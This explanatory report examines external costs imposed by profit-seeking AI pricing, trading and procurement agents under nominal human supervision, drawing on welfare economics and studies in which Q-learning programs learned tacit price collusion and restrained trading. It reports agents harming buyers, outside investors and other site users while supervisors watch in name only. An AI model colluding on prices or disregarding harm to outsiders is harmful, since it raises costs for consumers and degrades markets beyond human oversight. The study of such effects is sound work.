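# Externalities from profit-seeking AI agents operating in markets with nominal human supervision

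## Autonomous agents in markets and the people who supervise them

Firms increasingly let software act for them in markets. A retailer's program changes prices on its website, an investment firm's program trades shares, and a manufacturer's program orders supplies, all without a person approving each price, trade or order. Such software is an agent, meaning that it chooses and carries out market actions towards a goal, usually profit or something close to it, such as revenue or lower purchasing costs. The firm it acts for, the deployer, takes the profit and normally names a supervisor, who is formally responsible for watching the agent and nominally able to stop it.

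Human supervisors vary in how much they can do. Supervision is nominal when the supervisor lacks the information, understanding, time, authority or incentive to change anything. This may be true of someone who receives a weekly chart of 200,000 automatic price changes, even if they have the same job title as someone who approves ten prices a day and is in charge of them. The worry is that many agents under nominal supervision, each doing well for its own deployer, can together impose external costs, which fall on other people and which the deployer does not pay.

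*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five roles for people working with AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant gives guidance while the AI leads the work. An approver signs off the key steps of what the AI has prepared, and an observer sets limits in advance and then monitors outcomes. Nominal supervision is mainly a risk in the observer's role, though an approver who accepts everything also supervises in little more than name.

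### One decision from data to action

An online shop might use an AI agent to price headphones that cost the shop £40 a pair. From recent sales, stock levels and prices on rival websites, the agent estimates that the shop would sell 50 pairs a day at £60, 42 at £65 or 33 at £70. The expected daily profits are £1,000, £1,050 and £990, so the agent sets the price at £65, records the sales, and repeats the process an hour later. The supervisor, perhaps a product manager, set a floor of £50 and a ceiling of £90 some months ago, and the system alerts them only if a price reaches one of those limits.

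In testimony to the US Senate, Hedges (2026) used "algorithmic pricing" for all data-driven methods and "dynamic pricing" for the real-time ones. The law firm Skadden's *Weighing the Cost* (2026) lists personal data that some retail tools use to set a price for an individual customer, including location, browser history, past purchases and demographics.

A trading agent reads the latest prices, the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell), and sometimes news. Suppose it forecasts that a share will rise by 0.05% in the next minute, while fees and the gap between buying and selling prices would cost 0.02%. The trade looks worthwhile, so the agent works out how many shares it can buy within its position limit, sends the order, records the purchase once the exchange has matched it with a seller, and starts looking for a time to sell. Its supervisor sets the maximum position and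 loss and can halt the program, but the agent acts too quickly for anyone to review the order before it reaches the exchange. The order also shifts the price, and other firms' trading agents use the new price as data.

Procurement is slower and involves more written communication. A warehouse has nine days of cardboard left, and its usual supplier needs six days to deliver. The procurement agent forecasts use, asks several suppliers for quotes, compares them on price, delivery date and past reliability, perhaps negotiates by email, and places the order. It would typically be allowed to spend up to a limit, say £20,000, and would pass anything larger to a purchasing manager. Cardboard is easy to come by, but the same agent might also buy delivery slots, electricity or computing capacity, where one firm's purchase can leave less for everyone else.

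### Rules, learning and language models

The oldest agents follow fixed rules that people wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus 10%". A supervisor can read the rule and predict what the agent will do on its own, but it is harder to predict how two such agents will interact. If one shop's rule is to charge 25% more than its rival, and the rival's is to charge 1% less than the shop, each full round of updates raises prices by about 24%, and this continues until someone notices.

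With a learning algorithm, people specify the goal and the permitted actions, and the program learns from data which action suits each situation. The supervisor can still read the goal, but the behaviour is stored in a table or a large set of fitted numbers, and it may depend on what other firms' programs did while it was learning. Mills noted that many of the task-specific learning systems long familiar in finance had well-defined jobs and behaved predictably once deployed. This is less true of a program that keeps learning in a live market.

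Language-model agents use a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text, to make decisions. The deployer gives the agent instructions and market data in words, along with software tools for changing a price or placing an order. According to Mills, a genuine agentic system decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. He also complained that vendors apply the label loosely, including to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy. A deployer can instruct such an agent with a line of plain English, but its behavior is harder to predict. Mills warned that these models may give different answers to similar questions.

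The generations coexist, sometimes in one product. For example, a language model may choose the week's promotions while a learning algorithm estimates demand and a fixed rule blocks any price below cost.

### The competitive benchmark

Judging whether agents have pushed prices too high requires a price to compare with. The usual choice is the competitive benchmark, which is the price or profit in a one-shot Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, firms compete for a single round and none could earn more by changing only its own price.

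A small example makes it exact. Two shops sell similar but not identical goods, and each unit costs £2. If a shop charges p and its rival charges p′, the shop sells 14 − 2p + p′ units a day. Its own price drives customers away and its rival's price sends some over. Daily profit is therefore

(p − 2)(14 − 2p + p′),

and the price that maximises it, for a given rival price, is p = (18 + p′)/4. When both shops follow that formula, the only price at which neither wants to move is £6, and each shop earns £32.

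Both shops would earn more at £8, making £36 each. But at that price, each has an incentive to undercut the other. A shop that cuts to £6.50 while its rival stays at £8 earns £40.50, and the rival's earnings fall to £27. So £6 is the competitive benchmark in this market, and any higher price is supra-competitive.

The benchmark is well above the £2 cost because the goods differ and some customers will pay more for the one they prefer. (If the goods were identical and either shop could serve everyone, undercutting would drive the price down to cost.) A price well above cost is therefore no evidence of harm. The benchmark is also hard to establish outside a simulation. A researcher who writes the demand formula can calculate the benchmark exactly, but nobody sees the formula in a real market, so the benchmark there is an estimate that the firms' lawyers can dispute.

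### Q-learning

Q-learning is the trial-and-error method that many experiments on pricing agents use. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and each entry estimates the profit, present and future, from taking that action in that situation. After every action it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + δ·max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the situation, such as the prices both shops charged last time, and a is the action, the price the program charges now. Q(s,a) is the table's entry for that pair, and the arrow means "replace with". The reward r is the profit just earned. The action leads to a new situation, s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry for s′ across all available actions a′. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a pound in the next round is worth relative to a pound now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1,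 sets how far one new result moves the old estimate.

In the two-shop market, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, both shops charged £8 last round. The program now tries £6.50 and earns £40.50. If the best entry for the new situation is 320, the value of £32 a round for ever at that discount, the bracket comes to 40.5 + 0.9 × 320 = 328.5. If the old entry for undercutting was 350, the new one is 0.9 × 350 + 0.1 × 328.5 = 347.85. The estimate fell even though undercutting earned more that round than the £36 from staying at £8. The table is starting to reflect the lower profits that follow undercutting, although no programmer wrote anything about rivals or retaliation.

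Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest entry. Occasionally it picks one at random, since otherwise it would never learn about prices it had not tried. Learning is slow because with 15 possible prices and two shops there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries, and the program has to revisit each entry many times before the numbers settle. That is a reason to doubt that many shops run plain Q-learning on live customers. Researchers like the method because they can inspect every number in the table.

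### How much autonomy firms grant

The most detailed recent figures on autonomy come from British finance. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), in the trade publication DIGIT, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

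Of those 105 firms, 80% (about 84) had agents that support human decisions, 46% (about 48) had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% (about 23) had agents with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions. Only 2% (about two) had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement. The shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap.

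The 80% is the least relevant of these figures, because software that only advises leaves a person to act in the market. The 46% is more relevant, but the most common types of agent in the survey were for office productivity and coding. For each of executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes, DIGIT put the share of firms using agents at no more than 9%, or about nine firms, even counting those with plans for the coming year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times story of 13 November, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

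The survey may make firms look more cautious than they are, for two reasons. It asked about AI agents, so it probably misses much conventional trading software, which sends orders by formula without anyone approving each one. Its categories also describe formal arrangements, so a firm whose approver accepts everything without scrutiny would presumably still report conditional autonomy. The survey therefore cannot distinguish real supervision from nominal supervision. DIGIT's other governance figures are not reassuring on that point. Although 94% of the full-survey firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

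Estimates also depend on what counts as autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure unless the Alliance also counts agents that act within preset rules, which it may well do.

In the October survey, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material, compared with 35% two years earlier. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A supervisor at such a firm is responsible for a system that the firm may not understand and that several competitors may also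 be using.

Regulators do not expect the use of agents to stay limited. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, still regarded agent use in systemically important functions as limited (*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, Business Quarter, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" (*Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Banking Exchange).

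There is less data on shops. Sledge (2026), in *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing' as Bank of England warns*, reported a central bank survey in which about a third of firms planned to introduce demand-based pricing tools within a year, up from roughly a fifth the year before. These plans provide little evidence about whether a person will approve the tools' prices. Revionics (2026) announced that 67% of retailers expected to use AI for pricing within 18 months, but its survey had 98 respondents (Revionics, 2025), and the company sells pricing software, so it has an interest in the result.

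General surveys of AI use can at best give an upper limit on the share of firms that use AI agents for procurement. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. That figure covers every use of AI, so the share of those firms with an AI purchasing agent must be smaller, probably much smaller.

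### What firms and customers gain

Agents appeal to deployers because they work quickly and save labour. An agent can reprice a whole catalogue overnight or compare far more quotes than a purchasing clerk could. Customers can gain too, for example when a shop cuts the price of food that would otherwise spoil. Canada's Competition Bureau received more than 100 submissions on algorithmic pricing, and the benefits they described included quicker responses to market conditions, lower transaction costs and sometimes lower prices, according to Canadian Government Executive's *Algorithmic pricing under the microscope*. These benefits are respondents' opinions, and nobody measured the effects.

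In retail finance, Mills pointed to £300 billion sitting in low-interest accounts in Britain, which an agent acting for the saver could move to a better rate. Measured gains from AI in general are still small. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, though they expected productivity to rise by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Mills also expected AI to raise productivity in finance, but thought consumers would benefit only where firms remain accountable and markets stay competitive enough to pass the gains on.

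## What counts as an external cost

An external cost is a cost that someone imposes on other people and does not pay. Factory smoke is the standard example. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) describes how smoke in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on washing clothes, cleaning rooms and artificial light. The factory owner paid for coal and wages but not for the damage or the extra spending.

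In Pigou's description, person A provides a paid service to person B and incidentally helps or harms other people. A cannot charge them for the help, or they cannot make A pay for the harm. The investor's return (the "private net product") then differs from the return to everyone (the "social net product"). In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988), the economist Ronald Coase traced the later word "externality" to the 1950s and gave its usual definition as the effect of a decision on someone who is not a party to it. If A buys something from B, the effect on B does not count, but the effect on neighbours who hear noise from the deal does.

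A cost is external if it does not reduce the deployer's profit. The deployer counts as the actor because a software agent owns nothing and pays for nothing. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models how much AI a firm chooses to deploy when it might suffer a security breach. If a breach has probability p and would cost the firm L, the firm expects to lose pL. Outsiders lose a further e pounds for every pound the firm loses, so the full expected damage is (1 + e)pL. With a 2% chance of a £1 million loss and e = 0.5, the firm allows for its own expected loss of £20,000 and ignores the £10,000 that outsiders can expect to lose. In the model, the firm never deploys less AI than would be best for society, and it may deploy more.

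In a 1962 paper discussed on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine argued that an external cost matters for policy only if bearing it would change what the actor does. Suppose a trading agent's order delays other orders very slightly, and its deployer would send the order even if it had to pay for the delay. Charging the deployer would then only transfer money.

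### Losses that look similar

Harm to the deployer is not an external cost. If a pricing agent lists a £600 laptop at £60 and sells fifty before anyone notices, the shop is £27,000 worse off and has a strong reason to prevent a repeat.

A rival's loss from an ordinary price cut is also different. Some writers in Pigou's day thought a new railway should compensate the canals whose trade it took. Pigou called this a fallacy, because customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. Economists call such an effect a pecuniary externality because it reaches other people only through prices, whereas a technological externality, such as smoke, affects them directly.

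*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why price effects normally cancel. If the price of a good rises by £1 and people trade 1,000 units, buyers lose £1,000 and sellers gain £1,000. People also change how much they buy and sell, but for a small price change this hardly affects welfare, because everyone had already chosen the best quantity for themselves at a price that reflected the good's cost to society. This reasoning assumes competitive firms, so it doesn't hold when sellers can keep the price well above cost.

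### What a high price costs

Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − P units a day at a price of P pounds, and each unit costs £20 to make. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. With this demand, it is half the square of the quantity sold.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 80 | £0 | £3,200 | £3,200 |
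| £59 | 41 | £1,599 | £840.50 | £2,439.50 |
| £60 | 40 | £1,600 | £800 | £2,400 |

Profit is highest at a price of £60. Raising the price from £20 to £60 costs buyers £2,400 a day and brings sellers £1,600. Nobody receives the other £800, which is lost because sellers no longer make 40 units a day that buyers valued at between £20 and £60 each. An agent that counts only profit will make even the last increase, from £59 to £60, which earns sellers £1 a day and costs buyers £40.50.

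Economists usually class collusion as market power rather than an externality, because the buyer is a party to the purchase and most of what buyers lose goes to the sellers. Collusion counts as an external cost only if the term is read more widely, to include costs to buyers that the agent's objective leaves out. Pigou gives some support for this wider reading, since he treated monopoly as an additional reason for private and social returns to diverge. Buyers also have no say in whether the sellers' agents undercut each other, and someone who would have bought at £20 but not at £60 is not a party to any purchase.

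Under the wider reading, the cost to buyers is £2,400 and the loss to society as a whole is £800. Quoting the larger figure as the social loss would overstate it threefold.

### When price changes reduce total welfare

Price effects can do harm even when no seller has market power. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) argued this about markets that lack some kinds of insurance, in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out only if a particular event happens. Greenwald and Stiglitz generalised the point to markets where some people know more than others. For example, if buyers of used goods can judge only the average quality on offer, a seller who brings in bad goods makes the whole market less attractive, even for people selling good ones.

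Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that in such markets some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. They thought practically every economy has these imperfections, which implies that price effects nearly everywhere have some real cost or benefit. The result is hard to use because it doesn't show which effects are large. Greenwald and Stiglitz also set aside the politics of choosing the taxes.

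Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, studied fire sales, in which owners who are short of funds sell assets for less than the assets are worth to them. The fall in price can do harm in two ways. It can move money from people who badly need it at that moment to people who need it less, when no insurance against this was available. It can also reduce how much other owners can borrow against their assets.

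The borrowing effect can be large. Suppose a fund may borrow up to 80% of the value of its shares. It owns 1,000 shares at £10 each, so its limit is £8,000, and it owes £7,800. Another firm's agent then sells heavily and the price drops to £9, which cuts the fund's limit to £7,200, £600 less than it owes. Selling a share raises £9 to repay debt but also lowers the limit by £7.20, so each sale closes only £1.80 of the gap. The fund has to sell 334 shares, a third of its holding. This figure leaves out the further price drop caused by the fund's own sales, which also tightens the limit for the next fund. The agent that started this may have allowed for the lower price on its own shares, but it had no reason to allow for anyone else's borrowing limit.

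There is a social loss if the assets pass to someone who uses them less well, or if the fund has to abandon a sound investment for lack of credit. The fall in share prices doesn't measure this loss, since whoever buys at £9 may be getting a bargain. Dávila and Korinek proved that fire sales are neither necessary nor sufficient for inefficiency. If people can insure fully against a crash and borrowing limits do not depend on prices, a regulator facing the same constraints may be unable to improve on the outcome of even a severe fire sale. They also found that the collateral effect generally leads to too much borrowing, while the effect of moving money between people can lead to too much or too little.

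In the standard models, the possibility of fire sales leads people to invest too much beforehand. Kurlat's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Fire Sales* shows that they invest too little if prices are low because sellers know more than buyers. A sudden fall in prices is therefore weak evidence of an external cost until someone has looked at who had to sell and why.

### Four cases

**An agent undercuts a rival.** In the two-shop market described earlier, one shop's agent cuts its price from £8 to £6.50, and the rival's daily profit falls by £9, from £36 to £27. The first shop's customers save the same amount, because the six units it already sold each day are now £1.50 cheaper. The shop also sells three more units a day, and its daily profit rises by £4.50. The rival has a real grievance, but the price cut imposes no external cost.

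**Agents learn to keep prices high.** This is market power, and it counts as an external cost only on the wider reading. If the agents hold the price at £60 in the example above, society loses £800 a day, regardless of how they came to do so.

An agent's forced sale can lower an asset's price and force other owners to sell, because their borrowing limits depend on that price. This counts as an external cost if assets end up with owners who use them less well or if good investments lose their funding. A fall in the value of other shareholders' holdings is not enough by itself.

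**An agent floods a booking site with requests.** The resulting harm does not depend on prices. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes markets where AI agents search and negotiate, lists congestion among the problems that agents may bring.

Suppose an agent searches a booking site for cancelled restaurant tables, sending n thousand requests a day. Each extra thousand finds fewer tables than the last, so the deployer's daily profit in pounds is 12n − n². Every thousand requests also slows the site, which costs its other users £4 in total. Profit peaks at 6,000 requests, where the deployer makes £36 and the other users lose £24. At 4,000 requests, the deployer would make £32 and the other users would lose £16. The last 2,000 requests therefore earn the deployer £4 and cost the other users £8.

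The best number of requests is 4,000, not zero, because below that point an extra request is worth more to the deployer than it costs the other users. A charge of £4 per thousand requests would make the deployer bear that cost, so the agent would stop at 4,000. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same idea as a corrective tax on AI activity.

### The central argument

The worry about profit-seeking agents rests on three premises and a conclusion:

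1. The agent maximises its deployer's profit.
2. Some costs of what it does fall outside that profit.
3. Nobody with power over the agent bears those costs.
4. The agent therefore produces more of them than would be best for everyone taken together.

AI agents are often explicitly instructed to maximise profit. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment with language models, told a procurement agent that its goal was "the largest possible net profit" for a film studio. Real deployers can add other goals or limits, and an agent may pursue its goal badly, so the premise that agents maximise profit is only approximately true. The argument would not change much for an agent that maximises revenue or minimises purchasing costs, since neither goal takes harm to outsiders into account.

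In the booking site case, some costs are not counted in the deployer's profit, but the agent that undercuts a rival imposes no such costs.

The premise about power applies to the supervisor as well as the deployer. The deployer employs the supervisor and is unlikely to reward them for making other people's web pages load faster. Even a supervisor who understood the booking agent perfectly might leave it at 6,000 requests, because that number maximizes the employer's profit. Nominal supervision makes the problem worse, but real supervision does not solve it if the supervisor cares only about the deployer's interests.

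Two papers give further reasons to expect that nobody in charge will act. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of having AI do a task falls much faster than the cost of having a person check it. Firms then find it worthwhile to deploy agents without checking them, keeping the gains while other people carry much of the risk. This is a theoretical result, and it depends on human checking staying slow and expensive. (Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can safely take over the checking, because it may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.)

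*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes harms that arise when several firms' algorithms interact and the firms do not know what else is running. Even a supervisor who wanted to protect outsiders might not see the danger. This is an early concept paper, so it makes the problem plausible but does not show how common it is.

The premise fails wherever the deployer does have to pay, for instance because a court orders compensation or a site charges for requests.

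When activity is at its most profitable level, reducing it slightly costs the deployer almost nothing, because profit is flat at its peak. If the harm to other people rises with activity, a small enough reduction lowers that harm by more than it lowers profit, so it raises the combined total for the deployer and everyone else. The best reduction depends on how profit and harm change with activity, and it may be tiny.

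### Human firms, reputation and bargaining

Human firms also impose external costs, and Pigou's examples were landowners, builders and motorists. Showing that an agent will do more harm than the manager it replaces would need separate evidence. One possible difference is scale. Shahidi and colleagues expect cheap agents to take on tasks that nobody would have attempted before, and to search exhaustively where people would look at a sample. A person looking for a restaurant table might refresh the page ten times and give up, but an agent could keep going. A manager might also hold back out of decency, though it is hard to know how often that happens.

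Reputation is another possible restraint. Pigou discussed the case of tenants, who gain little from improving land that will soon return to its owner. A tenant known for leaving property in good condition can rent more easily and on better terms next time. Pigou thought this helped only a little, because tenants often went a long time between contracts.

Reputation can restrain a deployer only if the people harmed know who harmed them and the deployer wants something from them later. The booking site can probably identify the agent's account and block it, but the other users see only a slow page. The fund that had to sell 334 shares may never learn whose agent started the fall. Repeat dealing can also increase the harm, because competing sellers who expect retaliation for any price cut have a reason to keep prices high.

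The most important objection, from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), is that people can bargain over harm. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops, and adding a third animal destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third animal costs an extra $3 in compensation. If not, the farmer would pay up to $3 for the rancher not to keep it, so keeping it means giving up that payment. Either way, the rancher keeps the animal only if its value exceeds its other costs by more than $3. If bargaining costs nothing, the law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

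Coase also insisted that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Protecting the crops means less meat, and protecting the booking site's users means less profit for the deployer and perhaps fewer tables for its customers. If the agent made 2,000 fewer requests, the other users would gain £8 and the deployer would lose £4, so both sides would be better off if the users paid the deployer any amount between £4 and £8 to make that reduction.

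But suppose there are 2,400 other users. The £8 then comes to a third of a penny each, and none of them would spend even a minute arranging to pay it. According to Coase, a bargain involves finding the other party, explaining the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. He accepted that the costs of doing this often prevent a deal, and that they may be high when, for example, smoke affects a vast number of people. Changing the contract between the deployer and its customers would not help either because, as Pigou pointed out, the people harmed are not parties to it.

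Other obstacles would remain even if negotiation were easier. Each user would enjoy a faster site whether or not they contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The deployer has a reason to exaggerate how much the requests are worth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that bargaining can fail when each side is unsure what the other would accept, because pressing for better terms risks losing the deal. More capable AI may not fix this, since the problem comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill. A deal with one deployer also would not stop another from slowing the site.

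*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar obstacle among firms that harm one another by automating too much. Even if negotiation were free, an agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm would do better by automating than by holding back with the others.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents may greatly reduce the cost of finding people, negotiating and enforcing contracts, which could make some bargains easier. That strengthens Coase's objection for disputes between a few identifiable firms, but much less so when thousands of people each lose a fraction of a penny. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that it can be rational for each person to adopt an agent even though the overall result is poor, particularly where there are externalities.

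Coase did not think that a failed bargain by itself justified government action. A regulator would have to find out what the harm was worth and then run a scheme to reduce it, and both cost money. He even saw a presumption against intervening, because studies of American regulation had commonly found that it made matters worse, but he treated this as a question of fact whose answer could differ in other cases. At the booking site, cutting the requests to 4,000 would produce a net gain of £4 a day. A rule that cost £5 a day to enforce against that one agent would do more harm than good, but a rule that covered a thousand similar agents for the same £5 would be well worth having.

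## Collusion without an agreement among learning algorithms

In the last section's market, buyers want 100 − P units a day at price P, each unit costs £20, and a single seller would charge £60 and earn £1,600. If two firms sell the identical product there and both charge £60, they earn £800 each. But either firm could cut its price by a penny, serve every customer and earn almost the full £1,600. In a single round, that incentive drives the price down to £20 and both profits to zero.

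Members of a cartel agree not to undercut one another. In tacit collusion, firms neither communicate nor make an agreement, and each keeps its price high because it expects a cut to set off retaliation that would cost it more than the cut brings in. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) follows the economist Joseph Harrington in treating this scheme of reward and punishment as what makes high prices collusive.

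Prices can exceed the competitive benchmark without any such scheme. Programs may never learn that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that some economists call this spurious collusion, to distinguish it from the genuine kind. A firm that reprices faster than its rival can push up both firms' prices, and a software supplier that advises several competitors can push up theirs.

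### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose each firm expects the other to charge the high price until somebody undercuts, and the competitive price for ever afterwards. Economists call this a grim-trigger strategy. Let π_M be a firm's profit per round while both prices stay high, π_D its profit in the one round when it undercuts, and π_N its profit at the competitive benchmark. With δ as the discount factor, keeping the price high for ever is worth

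π_M + δπ_M + δ²π_M + … = π_M/(1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth

π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is at least as good when π_M ≥ (1 − δ)π_D + δπ_N, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_D − π_M)/(π_D − π_N).

In the example, π_M is £800, π_D is £1,600 (ignoring the penny) and π_N is zero, so δ must be at least 800/1,600 = 0.5. At 0.5, keeping the price high and undercutting are both worth £1,600. At 0.6, keeping the price high is worth £2,000 and undercutting is still worth £1,600. With four firms, each one's share of the monopoly profit falls to £400 and the threshold rises to 0.75, which is why economists expect collusion to be harder in a crowded market. The two shops from the first section earn £36 each at £8, £40.50 from undercutting and £32 at the benchmark, so their threshold is about 0.53.

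Software affects this calculation mainly through speed. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that if rivals detect a price cut quickly, the firm that made it earns extra profit only briefly. If the rival keeps its price at £60 for k rounds before responding, the condition for the two firms becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.9, collusion can survive a delay of six rounds but not seven. A program that checks competitors' prices every few minutes will rarely take that long to respond.

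The condition shows only that collusion can last. Charging £20 for ever is just as stable, and the formula doesn't explain how two firms that never communicate would arrive at £60. People find this kind of coordination hard. In early laboratory experiments that Calvano and colleagues cite, human sellers often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, although groups of three or four managed it in some later experiments.

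### Pricing programs in a simulated market

Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learning programs would learn to collude by trial and error, without being told to and with no means of communicating. They simulated a market with two firms selling slightly different products at a unit cost of 1, where the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price roughly 1.9. Each program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive one to just above the monopoly one, and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs picked prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation.

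To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is a firm's average profit at the end of the session and π_M is what it would earn if both firms charged the monopoly price. Δ is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 under perfect collusion.

Average Δ was between 70% and 90% across the combinations. Δ overstates how far prices rose, at least if demand resembles that of the two shops, because profit is almost flat near its peak. For the shops, Δ = 0.85 would mean a profit of £35.40 each, which they reach at a price of about £7.23, only about 60% of the way from £6 to £8.

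The result held up, in weaker form, when Calvano and colleagues made the market less convenient:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's unit cost | 71% |
| Demand that varies at random | 70% to 80% |
| A competitor that enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

They also tried conditions in which collusion would not be rational. In this market, a grim-trigger strategy can sustain collusion only if the discount factor, δ, is at least about 0.4. At 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could arise because the list of 15 prices did not include the exact competitive price. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, also ended up close to the competitive benchmark.

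In the best-known part of the study, the researchers made one trained program charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13% to roughly 1.54, which is still above the competitive price. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

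When the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less than the forced price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argued that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system merely returning to its resting point. They never saw a grim trigger strategy, in which a price cut leads to permanent retaliation. A program that occasionally tries random prices would soon have set off that retaliation by accident, leaving both firms stuck at low prices.

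### Trading programs that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) describes a comparable experiment in a simulated financial market. In the model, several speculators know what an asset is worth, and a Q-learning program trades for each of them. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, some long-term investors ignore short-run news, and a market maker sets the price in response to the orders.

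Colluding in such a market means trading less. Suppose a share is 12p too cheap, every 1,000 shares that speculators buy raise the price by 1p, and everyone trades at the final price. Two speculators who each maximise their own profit will buy 4,000 shares apiece, which leaves the share 4p too cheap and earns each of them £160. If each bought only 3,000, the share would stay 6p too cheap and each would earn £180. Outsiders who rely on the price to judge the company would then underestimate its value by more.

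The programs in the experiment learned to hold back in this way for one of two reasons. When there was little noise, they learned a price-trigger strategy. Each program could see the price but not the others' orders. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed close to the expected level, and a large deviation set off a spell of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits. This works only if an unexpected price reliably indicates that another speculator has traded more. It also requires a market where prices don't already fully reflect the asset's value, since otherwise there would be little profit to protect.

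Heavy noise makes that kind of monitoring impossible, yet the programs still earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues traced this to a bias in the learning, in which unlucky results have a more lasting effect than lucky ones. Suppose aggressive trading earns £100 on average and cautious trading £90, the program's estimates start out correct, and the learning rate is 0.1, leaving out future profits for simplicity. If aggressive trading loses £200 in an unlucky round, its estimate falls to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = £70. Cautious trading now looks better, so the program rarely tries aggressive trading again and the error remains. If aggressive trading had instead earned £400 in a lucky round, its estimate would have risen to £130, but the program would have kept trading aggressively and later results would have brought the estimate back down.

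Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In a later summary of the work, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein reports collusive profits at low and high levels of noise, but not in between. More noise weakens the price-trigger strategy and strengthens the bias. The extra profit comes mainly from long-term investors under the first mechanism and from noise traders under the second.

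Both mechanisms reduced liquidity, making it harder to trade without moving the price, and both made prices less informative. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that this has effects beyond trading because firms depend on financial markets to raise capital. A company whose shares stay mispriced may pay more to raise money even though it never dealt with any of these programs. That would be an external cost even in the narrow sense, but the experiment did not include such companies or estimate this cost.

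Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept. Goldstein goes further, arguing that such results carry over well to real markets because a program, unlike a person, doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. This addresses only one of the usual doubts about experiments, and leaves open whether real trading firms use programs like these and whether real markets resemble the model. Goldstein acknowledges that no data exist on which traders use which algorithms.

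### Punishment or failed learning

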